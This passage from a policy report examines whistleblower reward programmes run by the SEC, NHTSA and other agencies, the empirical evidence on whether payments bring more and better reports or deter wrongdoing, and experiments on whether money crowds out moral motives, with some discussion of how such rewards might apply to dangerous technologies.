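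SEC staff then decide whether the tip is worth pursuing. If they open an investigation, she may spend many hours explaining test records and suggesting witnesses, usually without learning how the case is going. Suppose the company settles for $12 million. Because the sanction exceeds $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the engineer has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which she can contest before the commission issues a final order.

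By law, the award must be between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. If several whistleblowers qualify, they divide that amount between them. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes how the agency sets the percentage:

- It presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30 per cent if that would come to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her. Limited help from her can overcome the presumption.
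- In larger cases, it gives more for important information, for extensive help, for reports of harm that is still going on, and for having used the company's internal reporting system.
- It gives less to someone who delayed unreasonably, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the internal system. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct.

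Thirty per cent of $12 million is $3.6 million, so the engineer would probably receive the maximum. The presumption stops applying once the SEC collects about $16.7 million, because 30 per cent of that is $5 million. With a sanction of $20 million, she could receive from $2 million to $6 million, depending on how the commission judged her contribution. Her lawyer would normally take a share of any award.

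The penalty for delay makes sense for fraud, where each month of silence may cost investors money. It is harder on someone who suspects a technical danger and wants to rerun a test before accusing anyone. The SEC penalises only unreasonable delay, but that person can't know in advance how long a delay it will consider reasonable.

Several years usually pass between a tip and a payment, because the SEC must finish its investigation, win or settle the case, collect the money and then decide who deserves a share. The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund set up by Congress and replenished by sanctions from wrongdoers, so awards do not come out of victims' compensation. In fiscal 2025 the fund paid whistleblowers $170 million, but the SEC made only about $60 million in new awards that year, so much of the money was presumably for earlier awards.

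A whistleblower can also give a useful tip and receive nothing. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified key witnesses and documents, and saved the staff a lot of time. The SEC granted an award but made no payment because it had not collected any money by the time of its final order.

### How many whistleblowers the SEC pays

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The law firm Orrick (2026) gives a larger figure for the same year, 53,753, which includes complaints and referrals of every kind. About 11 per cent of the whistleblower tips were about corporate disclosures and finances, the category that would probably include the battery engineer's report.

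Over the same year, the SEC gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about 15 per cent of the people whose claims it decided received one. The chance for someone sending a tip is far lower, because most tips never lead to a case in which anybody can apply for an award. Excluding the two prolific senders, there were about 300 tips for every award, though the awards relate to tips from earlier years.

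The totals also change sharply from year to year. The table combines figures from the 2025 report, the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a summary from a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awarded | Average per person |
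|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards account for much of this variation. The largest so far was $279 million in 2023, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Awards up to the end of fiscal year 2023 totalled almost $2 billion, according to the same page, and the three years in the table bring that to about $2.4 billion.

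The SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower award claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. In August, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) still reported only a marginal increase in the total awarded over the previous year. The final total was more than double that of 2025, so the SEC probably made some large awards in the last weeks of the fiscal year. Smoak nevertheless thinks the agency has become stingier than in its years of "blockbuster awards".

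Future awards may be smaller, because they depend on sanctions. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with a record $8.2 billion in 2024, over half of which came from one cryptocurrency case. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case in 2026 and the agency collected every dollar, awards of 30 per cent would total about $330 million. A worker's reward therefore depends on how active the regulator is several years later, which she can't predict when deciding whether to risk her career.

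### Paying for reports of dangerous vehicles

The SEC's programme can reward the battery engineer only because her employer lied to investors. The US vehicle-safety programme pays for information about the physical danger itself, which makes it the closest existing model for other dangerous technologies.

Congress created it in the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, runs it. As Covington's *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule* (2024) explains, a whistleblower can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the sanctions collected if her original information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. This is the SEC's formula, but the vehicle law differs in several other ways:

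- Only current and former workers and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can qualify. The SEC will also pay an outsider who works out a fraud from public documents.
- The information must relate to a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to notify or report as the law requires, and the problem must be likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Life Is a Highway* reproduces the definition. Nobody needs to have died.
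- If the company has an internal reporting system that protects workers from retaliation, the whistleblower must generally use it. She can skip this step if she reasonably expects retaliation or reasonably believes that the company already knows.
- Directors, officers, auditors and compliance staff can qualify, as Wilson, Hodgkins and colleagues (2024), in *NHTSA Publishes Whistleblower Program Final Rule*, point out. The SEC usually excludes people in these jobs, with some exceptions.
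- NHTSA may pay an award but does not have to. The SEC must pay everyone who qualifies.

Opening the programme to compliance staff makes sense for safety reports, because people whose job is to look for defects are often the first to find them. The same would be true of safety testers at companies developing other dangerous technologies.

Congress gave NHTSA 18 months, until mid-2017, to write detailed rules for the programme. According to Morgan Lewis' *NHTSA Promulgates Final Rule on Whistleblower Program* (2025), the agency did not propose them until April 2023 and issued them in December 2024 without substantive changes. The new administration then delayed enforcing them until 20 March 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025).

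By then NHTSA had paid its first whistleblower. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the agency in 2016 that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its Theta II engine, according to Claims Journal (2021). The flaw could make engines seize and catch fire, as Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) describes. In November 2020 NHTSA concluded that Hyundai and its sister company Kia had been too slow to recall over 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. The companies agreed to penalties of $210 million. Kim received the maximum award a year later, about five years after his report.

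NHTSA calculated the award from the $81 million that the companies had paid in cash:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total penalties in the settlements | $210 million |
| Safety improvements the companies had to fund | $56 million |
| Penalties due only if they broke the agreements | $73 million |
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million |
| Kim's award (30% of $81 million) | $24.3 million |

Kim therefore received about 11.6 per cent of the $210 million headline penalty. Thirty per cent of the full amount would have been $63 million. Spending $56 million on safety was probably better for drivers than sending it to the Treasury, but it reduced the base for Kim's award by the same amount. Under this formula, a whistleblower receives less when the regulator accepts safety improvements in place of a larger fine.

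NHTSA could collect a penalty because carmakers have a legal duty to report safety defects within five working days of identifying them. Hyundai and Kia paid for late recalls and inaccurate reports, not simply for building a bad engine. Such a duty makes it an offence to conceal a danger, so a regulator can impose a penalty without waiting for a catastrophe. Without that duty, Kim might have received no award, even if his evidence had been just as useful to drivers.

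The regulator of a new technology would also lack another of NHTSA's advantages, its decades of experience in deciding what counts as a defect.

### Tax, commodities and cartels

Other programmes mostly follow the same pattern, with different thresholds and more or less discretion for officials.

| Programme | Subject of the report | Usual payment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax | Unpaid federal tax | 15–30% of the money collected | More than $2 million in dispute |
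| US commodities | Breaches of commodities and derivatives law | 10–30% of the sanction | Sanction over $1 million |
| US antitrust | Price fixing and similar crimes | 15–30% of the criminal fine | Fine of at least $1 million, effect on the Postal Service |
| South Korea | Breaches of listed laws on health, safety, the environment, consumers and competition | A share of the money the state recovers, or a discretionary award | A recovery, or a benefit to the public |
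| UK tax | Serious tax avoidance and evasion | 15–30% of the tax collected | At least £1.5 million collected |
| UK competition | Cartels | Up to £250,000 | Officials' judgement of the information's value |

The American tax programme is especially slow. The Internal Revenue Service pays only once the taxpayer can no longer dispute the bill or claim the money back, and whistleblowers commonly wait around ten years. A reward that distant would be a weak incentive to report a danger that might materialise within two or three years.

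The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) runs a programme much like the SEC's under the same 2010 law, and its awards vary just as much. In September 2026 it granted 15 awards worth over $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*), about as much as the SEC awarded in the whole fiscal year. Two months later it granted a little over $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, 2026, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*).

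The antitrust programme began in July 2025 without a new law. The Justice Department relies on the Postal Service's existing power to pay for information about crimes that affect it, so a reported cartel must have some effect on the mail service, its revenue or its property. The department announced its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. Officials can apparently sometimes use old statutes to pay whistleblowers, but only within those statutes' limits.

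Britain has long been warier than America of paying whistleblowers, but in November 2025 its tax authority introduced a scheme much like the American one. It bases the reward on the unpaid tax, excluding penalties and interest. The Competition and Markets Authority, which investigates cartels, pays a discretionary reward, capped since 2023 at £250,000. The cap makes the cost predictable, but a senior manager who expects to lose her career might consider even the maximum poor compensation.

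South Korea's programme covers the widest range of physical dangers. Its law on public-interest reporting, in force since 2011, applies only to breaches of several hundred listed statutes, including many on health, safety and the environment. If a report brings the state money, the whistleblower can claim a share. If it brings in none but serves the public interest, for example by preventing an accident, the country's anti-corruption commission can grant a smaller award. The commission can also provide relief money for costs such as medical treatment, legal fees and lost wages.

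## Do paid programmes bring useful reports and reduce wrongdoing?

Awards and recoveries cannot show whether a whistleblower reward programme reduces wrongdoing, although agencies like to cite the sums they have paid out as a sign that rewards work. Recoveries rise when a programme catches more fraud, but also when there is more fraud to catch, and a programme that deterred all fraud would recover nothing. Some of the money would have been recovered anyway, through audits or from workers who would have reported without a reward.

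Judging a programme requires estimating how many reports would have arrived without the payments and how much wrongdoing would have followed without the reports. Nobody can observe either, so most of the studies below rely on quirks of the law that gave some workers more to gain from reporting than others.

### Does money bring more reports?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and excluded smaller companies, cases that judges dismissed and settlements below $3 million. They then went through about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent).

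In health care, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to financial rewards. The government pays for much of American health care, so a worker who discovers a fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit. Three such cases in the sample had already settled, and the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

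Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so Dyck and colleagues checked whether the gap came from heavier regulation, or from flatter organisations in which more workers can see what executives are doing. The gap persisted after they accounted for both. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, so the comparison depends on few cases. The comparison also can't show that rewards brought more frauds to light in total. If a nurse hoping for a payment reports a fraud that an auditor would have found a year later, the employees' share of exposed frauds goes up but the total stays the same.

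Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to an experiment. Between 1994 and 2007, three American federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised what a whistleblower could expect to receive from a False Claims Act suit. One ruling let whistleblowers recover more than the amount alleged in their original complaint, and another allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. Each ruling bound only the trial courts in that appeals court's region, so the study used 5,138 suits to compare changes in those courts with changes in trial courts elsewhere.

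The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more suits. Dey and colleagues found no matching fall in other courts, which suggests that whistleblowers were not simply moving their cases to where rewards were larger. Suits that the Justice Department brought itself changed less, so increased government activity probably doesn't explain the result either.

This is the better evidence that larger payments bring more reports, though the effect is fairly small and the rewards were already large before they were increased. A country offering rewards for the first time might see a much bigger response, or attract a different kind of whistleblower, and the three rulings can't show which.

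Dey and colleagues also looked at whether payments make up for what whistleblowers lose. They estimated that whistleblowers' yearly income ended up about 8.6 per cent ($6,500) below that of similar colleagues, although they had to infer income from the neighbourhood where each person lived. They compared this loss with an expected award of about $140,000, which they calculated by multiplying the chance that a suit settled (18.5 per cent) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20 per cent).

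That average includes the more than four in five whistleblowers who would receive nothing. On the same figures, a whistleblower whose suit settled would receive about $760,000. Payment also took four years on average, so it would be little help to someone who has just lost her salary.

### Do companies behave better afterwards?

A successful suit can discourage wrongdoing in two ways. Companies may abandon the practice that the whistleblower exposed, which economists call specific deterrence. They may also become more careful about fraud in general, known as general deterrence. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated specific deterrence in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans.

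He studied four groups of suits, each about one billing practice, and compared what Medicare spent on the practice after the first suit with what it would probably have spent without the suits. He estimated the latter by combining other kinds of spending that had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years, into an artificial comparison that closely matched the suspect spending until the first suit. For one practice, he used other hospitals instead. He counted the difference between actual and estimated spending over the next five years as the effect of the suits, after allowing for any change in spending on substitute treatments.

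| Alleged practice | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating costs to collect extra payments for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.92 |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Keeping patients in hospital unnecessarily for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
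| Admitting patients who did not need a hospital bed | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.09 |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.91 |

More than nine tenths of the saving comes from the first practice. The suits over the other practices saved about $1.46 billion against $987 million in settlements, or roughly $1.50 per dollar of settlement. The hospitals in the first group exploited a payment formula that applied before 2004, so some of the fall in spending may come from Medicare changing its rules rather than from fear of lawsuits.

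The result also depends on how fast the suspect spending would have grown. When Leder-Luis assumed no growth, the total saving fell to $5.56 billion. That is still large compared with the government's costs. He calculates that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health-care whistleblower suits in 2018.

A more serious limitation is that he chose the largest successful suits for which he could trace the spending. Only 35.7 per cent of the health-care suits in his data recovered any money. His estimates show that a few reports were extremely valuable, but not what a typical report is worth. He also does not estimate what government investigators might have achieved without the False Claims Act.

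A whistleblower can help the government win a very large settlement over conduct that regulators are about to permit. The manufacturer of Botox settled suits claiming that it had illegally promoted the drug for headaches, and about two months later the Food and Drug Administration approved it for migraine. Medicare's spending on the drug ended up slightly higher than the comparison predicted.

Accounting fraud is harder to study than overbilling because there is no equivalent of Medicare's claims records. The Dodd-Frank Act also offered rewards to workers at every listed company at once, which left no unaffected companies to compare with. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) partly got around this by using companies whose workers could already earn rewards as the comparison. Some states had false claims laws under which whistleblowers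 could earn rewards for exposing accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested. The SEC's programme, which began in 2011, should have changed less for workers at those companies, so Berger and Lee looked at whether other companies improved more.

Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates how likely it is that managers have manipulated a company's accounts. At companies newly exposed to rewards, this estimated likelihood fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to the comparison companies. In a separate summary, they report that it had also fallen by 11.5 per cent when companies first became subject to the state laws, and fell further where whistleblowers stood to gain more money.

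That last finding matters because the Dodd-Frank Act added protection for whistleblowers as well as rewards, and the main result can't separate their effects. An F-score is also only a warning sign, so a company that learned to make false accounts look normal would improve its score. Berger and Lee found no effect on audit fees, but they did not assess other possible costs to companies.

*A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviews other evidence of deterrence. It cites research by Wiedman and Zhu that found less aggressive financial reporting after Dodd-Frank, and a study of an Israeli reward programme that found a deterrent effect on tax evasion. It also cites Wilde, who found that companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported less for at least two years afterwards, though his study was not about rewards. Rewards therefore probably deter some financial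 wrongdoing, but how much is far less certain, and the ten-to-one return in Medicare is a poor guide.

### Why British regulators said no

In 2013, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sent staff to the United States to study its reward programmes, but the staff were not persuaded. Their *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) warns that rewards might attract malicious reports and rumours, and that someone might lure colleagues into an insider-dealing scheme in order to report them. It adds that a court might doubt a witness who stood to gain from a conviction, and that large payments would go to well-paid people for doing what was arguably already their duty.

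The regulators also said that the American agencies had seen no significant rise in the number or quality of reports, that hardly anyone had yet received an award, and that the programmes were complex and costly to administer. They added that British whistleblowers wanted better protection for everyone rather than large payments to a tiny minority.

This was a reasonable account of programmes only three years old, but weak evidence about what would happen once more whistleblowers had been through the process and other workers had heard about it. The regulators relied on conversations with officials, lawyers and whistleblower groups, and did not compare similar workers with and without rewards. A simple count of reports would not have shown whether rewards worked, because by the regulators' own figures, whistleblowing cases at the FCA rose by 55 per cent in 2012 and 42 per cent in 2013 with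 no rewards on offer.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, complain that even important institutions have made claims about rewards with "no empirical backing". They review the American programmes and conclude that the common fears about rewards have not come true. Because payment might damage a witness's credibility, they suggest that in cartel cases authorities pay the first person who reports and rely in court on a second, who receives leniency but no money.

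Research since 2014 supports Nyreröd and Spagnolo over the regulators on deterrence. It is still unclear whether rewards improve the tips that financial regulators receive, because Dey and colleagues counted lawsuits, and Berger and Lee examined company accounts. Nyreröd and Spagnolo themselves call for more research into national characteristics that could make rewards less effective outside the United States.

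### Do paid whistleblowers bypass their employers?

Companies often complain that rewards encourage workers to go straight to the government. The Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group, argues in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that the Act undermines companies' own compliance programmes. It proposes limiting the award to 10 per cent for anyone who sues without first using the employer's reporting system. The British regulators had a similar worry because they were trying to persuade banks to build better internal systems.

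Dey and colleagues tested this with court documents from 1,335 suits by employees. Just over half of the whistleblowers (897 of 1,666) had reported internally first. If money led people to skip that step, the share of suits with an earlier internal report should have fallen after the three rulings raised potential payments. They found no significant change, and their estimates suggest that a fall of more than about 1.5 percentage points is unlikely. They also cite interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues with a small group of qui tam whistleblowers, nearly all of whom had first tried to fix the problem internally.

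These figures probably understate how often workers report internally first, because a problem that a company fixes after an internal report seldom leads to a lawsuit. They don't show what would happen without rewards, since everyone in the data already had the chance of one. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that each increase in rewards further reduces internal reporting.

Workers who bypass their employer may have good reason. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, and that such companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Of the 897 whistleblowers who did report internally, 60 per cent said in their lawsuits that the company had ignored the issue, and only 6 per cent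 said that it had opened an investigation. Companies that handle complaints well will rarely appear in a sample of lawsuits, but cutting the awards of everyone who goes straight to the government would penalise workers at the worst companies most.

### Do larger rewards bring weaker claims?

Dey and colleagues found that the average suit improved as the number of suits rose after the three rulings, even though larger rewards give workers with doubtful claims more reason to sue. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating suits in the affected courts, which the researchers take as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of suits that the government joined rose by 3.2 per cent, and the share that settled rose by 3 per cent. Dyck and colleagues had earlier found that a smaller share of shareholder suits were frivolous in health care, where rewards are common,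 than in other industries.

Part of the improvement may come from changed incentives for settling and joining suits. The earliest of the three rulings limited the Justice Department's power over settlements in suits it had not joined. Dey and colleagues, drawing on work by the law professor David Engstrom, note that this gave whistleblowers and companies a reason to agree on a larger payment in exchange for releasing the company from more of the government's claims. The department might then join more suits to prevent such deals. In the courts covered by that ruling, more settlements and more government involvement would therefore not necessarily mean better claims. Engstrom's studies describe qui tam suits and their settlements in detail but, as Leder-Luis points out, do not measure the law's effect on health-care providers' behaviour.

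The longer record is less encouraging. In Leder-Luis's data, the number of health-care suits that ended in a settlement levelled off at around 75 a year after 1995, while the total number of suits kept growing, and most now end in dismissal. The later suits may have been weaker, or the Justice Department may have had only enough lawyers to settle about 75 cases a year, in which case some good claims failed because it lacked the staff to pursue them. Settlements also became much larger, from a total of $80.6 million in 1995 to more than $4 billion in 2012, although one drug company accounted for $1.5 billion of the 2012 figure.

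On balance, the fear that larger rewards mainly attract worthless claims looks wrong for qui tam suits, although most of them still fail.

### Who sorts the tips?

Lawyers screen qui tam suits before they reach the government, because a whistleblower can't sue without a lawyer, and lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to refuse a weak case. By contrast, anyone can send the SEC a tip for free. According to KU Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022), the agency received nearly 50 tips every working day in 2021 and had only a few dozen people to sift through them.

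Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, thinks that private lawyers now do much of the sifting of tips. *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes his study of every successful SEC whistleblower up to 2020. Those with lawyers received five times as much money in total as those without. Clients of one law firm received a fifth of all the money, and clients of lawyers who had worked at the SEC received about a quarter. Platt estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries kept as much as $300 million, close to a third of what the public spent on rewards.

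Platt suspects that connections matter more than they should. That could explain his figures, but so could experienced lawyers choosing stronger cases and presenting them better. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare tips of similar quality from well-connected lawyers and from everyone else, including tips that failed. Either way, whistleblowers are at a disadvantage if no experienced lawyer will represent them, and those who find one may have to give them 30 to 40 per cent of the award.

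This system also favours reports that are likely to produce more money, because a lawyer who depends on a share of the award has little reason to take on a warning that will never lead to a fine, however serious it is.

### What carries over to dangerous technologies

None of these studies examines the American vehicle-safety programme, which would be hard to study in the same way because it made its first award only in 2021. Kim Gwang-ho, the Hyundai engineer who received that award, had reported the engine flaw years earlier, so his case is weak evidence on whether awards bring other engineers forward.

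The closest evidence on physical harm comes from medicine. Leder-Luis cites two studies: Howard and Desai found that hospitals under investigation for false claims performed fewer angioplasties (a procedure to widen blocked arteries), and Howard and McCarthy found that enforcement reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. These studies suggest that the kind of enforcement whistleblowers often trigger can spare patients unnecessary procedures. But doctors perform such procedures thousands of times a year and bill for each one, so a change in their behaviour is easy to detect.

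The findings on accounting fraud probably transfer best to false statements about safety. A company that hides a bad test result resembles one that hides a loss, because insiders know the truth, outsiders have trouble checking, and managers can put things right before anyone reports the company. Berger and Lee think the risk that someone will report for a reward gives managers a reason to do so. The same risk could push an AI company to publish accurate safety test results, but only if the law set penalties for false or incomplete results that were large enough to fund a worthwhile award.

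There is much less reason to expect rewards of this kind to reveal lawful dangers. The FCA and PRA reported that fewer than 1 per cent of their whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty, and that they handled most through supervision, without a fine. A good response to a warning about a dangerous technology might likewise be to delay a launch or repeat a test, which would leave no fine to share with the whistleblower.

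Leder-Luis points out that a qui tam award grows with the damage already done, although much of a report's value may lie in the damage it prevents. A whistleblower who stops a fraud in its first month may save the government a lot of money and receive very little. The same would be true of someone who warned early about a dangerous technology.

Success would also be hard to recognise. Leder-Luis could see spending fall month by month in Medicare's bills, but a programme that cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4 per cent might run for decades before anyone could tell whether it had worked. Its managers would have to rely on earlier signs, such as how long before a product's release reports arrive, how many hold up under investigation, and how often a company's published test results match its internal ones.

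## Why do people report, and does money weaken the moral motive?

Whistleblowers mostly give moral reasons for reporting. If those reasons are genuine, a reward might attract people who want money but deter others who would have reported without being paid. A rise in the total number of tips could hide that loss.

### What whistleblowers say about their motives

Beri and Baker looked for motives in their 30 well-known cases, typically spending 90 minutes to three hours on each. They relied on interviews and news reports, and counted a motive only if the evidence was clear. The table gives the number of cases for each motive.

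| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Fame or esteem | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, compared with 27 per cent who had a financial one. Only 3 per cent clearly wanted fame or esteem, but the true figure could be as high as 37 per cent because many cases were unclear. Motives were often mixed, and a third had a grudge.

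The figure for money is low partly because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The figure for moral concern is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because the sample contains only well-known, successful cases. Someone who exposed a fraud out of greed is less likely to become well known, and anyone who does has reason to describe their motives generously. Beri and Baker compared several versions of each story to try to correct for flattering accounts, but they couldn't account for the missing cases, since failed reports seldom become public.

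The same people also had strong reasons to stay silent. At least 47 per cent expected to lose social standing, at least 43 per cent feared retaliation, and at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act.

Interviews with people who stood to gain a lot of money are more informative about rewards. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 qui tam cases that drug companies had settled. After legal fees and taxes, the 26 received between $100,000 and $42 million, with a median of $3 million. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them. Eleven cited integrity, seven cited public safety, seven cited justice, and five feared being blamed if the fraud came out some other way.

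Kesselheim and colleagues warn that people may have given the answer that sounded best. But only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others had consulted a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had acted because family and friends urged them to. The reward may still have mattered more than they realised, because a lawyer who will earn a share of an award has good reason to suggest a suit. Money can therefore turn a moral complaint into a legal case even if the client never thinks about the reward.

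### How payment could weaken a moral motive

Crowding out is the weakening of a moral motive when somebody offers payment for the same act. Underhill's *Money That Costs Too Much* gives professionalism and civic duty as examples of motives that may weaken. In 2006, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that this happens because people do good partly to show others, and themselves, that they are good. A worker who risks her job to report wrongdoing with no reward on offer gives clear evidence of her principles. If the same report could earn her $3 million, nobody can be sure why she made it, so she can expect less credit.

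Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, use a simple model that makes this trade-off explicit. In slightly rearranged form, an employee reports if

*m* + 2*a*(2*p* − 1) + 2*b*(2*q* − 1) > 0

Here *m* is the money she gains by reporting rather than staying silent, *p* is how likely she thinks reporting is to be right, and *q* is how likely she thinks others are to approve. The weights *a* and *b* are how much she cares about doing right and about approval.

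Suppose she loses 5 by reporting, thinks the chance of approval is 80 per cent, and has a *b* of 10. Leaving aside her own moral view, her total is −5 + 12 = 7, so she reports. A reward of 10 turns her loss of 5 into a gain of 5. But if the reward makes her think people will see her as greedy, and she lowers her estimate of the chance of approval to 30 per cent, her total falls to 5 − 8 = −3 and she stays silent. Payment could also reduce *p*, if she thinks it is wrong to take money for getting a colleague into trouble.

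Whether rewards do this in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it in surveys, laboratories and one large field experiment.

### Rewards, fines and duties

For *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed a representative panel of over 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering that their employer was committing fraud. The laws in these scenarios offered protection or a reward, required reporting, or fined people who stayed silent. Participants who already felt strongly about reporting gave similar answers whatever the law. Those who felt less strongly were most willing to report when the reward or fine was high. In some cases, offering a reward made participants less willing to report.

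This is some evidence of crowding out, but it covers only what people said they would do. Participants also predicted that they would report more often than other people would, which suggests that some were overestimating their own willingness to report.

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) had 505 people decide whether to report wrongdoing, with real money at stake. Participants were in groups of five, and each began with 100 points. One participant could take 40 points from another and split them equally with a third. A fourth participant acted as the authority and could punish the wrongdoer by deducting points, but she learned what he had done only if someone told her. Reporting cost 6 points, worth 30 euro cents. The small reward and fine were 10 points each, and the large ones were 50 points each, or €2.50. In another version, the instructions simply said that participants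 had to report. The table shows the percentage willing to report.

| Incentive | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Harmed by it | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 71 | 33 |
| Duty only | 47 | 41 | 76 | 55 |
| Small reward | 44 | 88 | 100 | 77 |
| Large reward | 78 | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Small fine | 87 | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| Large fine | 94 | 89 | 100 | 94 |

Rewards did not crowd out reporting in this experiment. Even the small reward, worth 20 cents after the cost of reporting, more than doubled it. Fines for silence worked slightly better, but the experimenters always knew who had kept quiet. A regulator usually doesn't, so it often couldn't enforce such a fine. The duty to report raised reporting at almost no cost, even though participants were anonymous and faced no penalty for ignoring it.

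The people who gained from the misconduct are the closest match to an engineer whose shares will rise if her company launches on time. Few of them reported without an incentive, and they were the only group for whom the size of the reward seemed to matter. The evidence for that difference is weak because each group had fewer than 20 people.

In a second experiment, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the authority had gained or lost from the misconduct. Participants who had lost points reported 76 per cent of the time to an authority that had also lost, but only 41 per cent to one that had gained. Their wariness was justified, because authorities that had gained deducted an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 73 for those that had lost. A manager whose bonus depends on a product launch is in much the same position as the authority that gained, and rewarding the whistleblower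 would not make the manager more likely to act.

### When other people can judge the whistleblower

Butler and colleagues tested whether rewards weaken the wish for approval. They divided 471 participants at a Californian university into "firms" of a manager and two employees, and a "public" of six people. The firms first did team-building tasks with shared earnings, to create some loyalty. The manager could then break the rules to double a fund that the firm shared, but breaking them cost each member of the public $1. An employee who reported this paid $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In half of the versions, the employee also received a $5 reward.

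The experimenters also varied whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money. The table shows the percentage of employees who were willing to report.

| Did the public know of its losses? | Could the public judge? | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19 | 59 |
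| No | Yes | 9 | 40 |
| Yes | No | 23 | 21 |
| Yes | Yes | 18 | 57 |

Rewards greatly increased reporting in both versions where the public could judge whistleblowers, although they should have worked worst there if they made people look greedy. The public did not seem to mind the payments. Among members of the public who knew of their losses, 63 per cent sent a smiling face to paid whistleblowers and 39 per cent to unpaid ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Nobody sent a frown to a whistleblower who had been eligible for a reward.

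Rewards made no difference when the public knew of its losses but could not respond. Butler and colleagues suggest that payment may have displaced the employees' private satisfaction in doing the right thing. They did not design the experiment to test this, and each of the eight groups had only about 26 employees, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Another finding is more relevant to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. When the public did not know it had lost money, the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points, probably because employees expected people to see them as disloyal. A worker who reveals a hidden, uncertain risk also faces a public that does not yet feel harmed, so she may need confidentiality more than someone who exposes a fraud with obvious victims.

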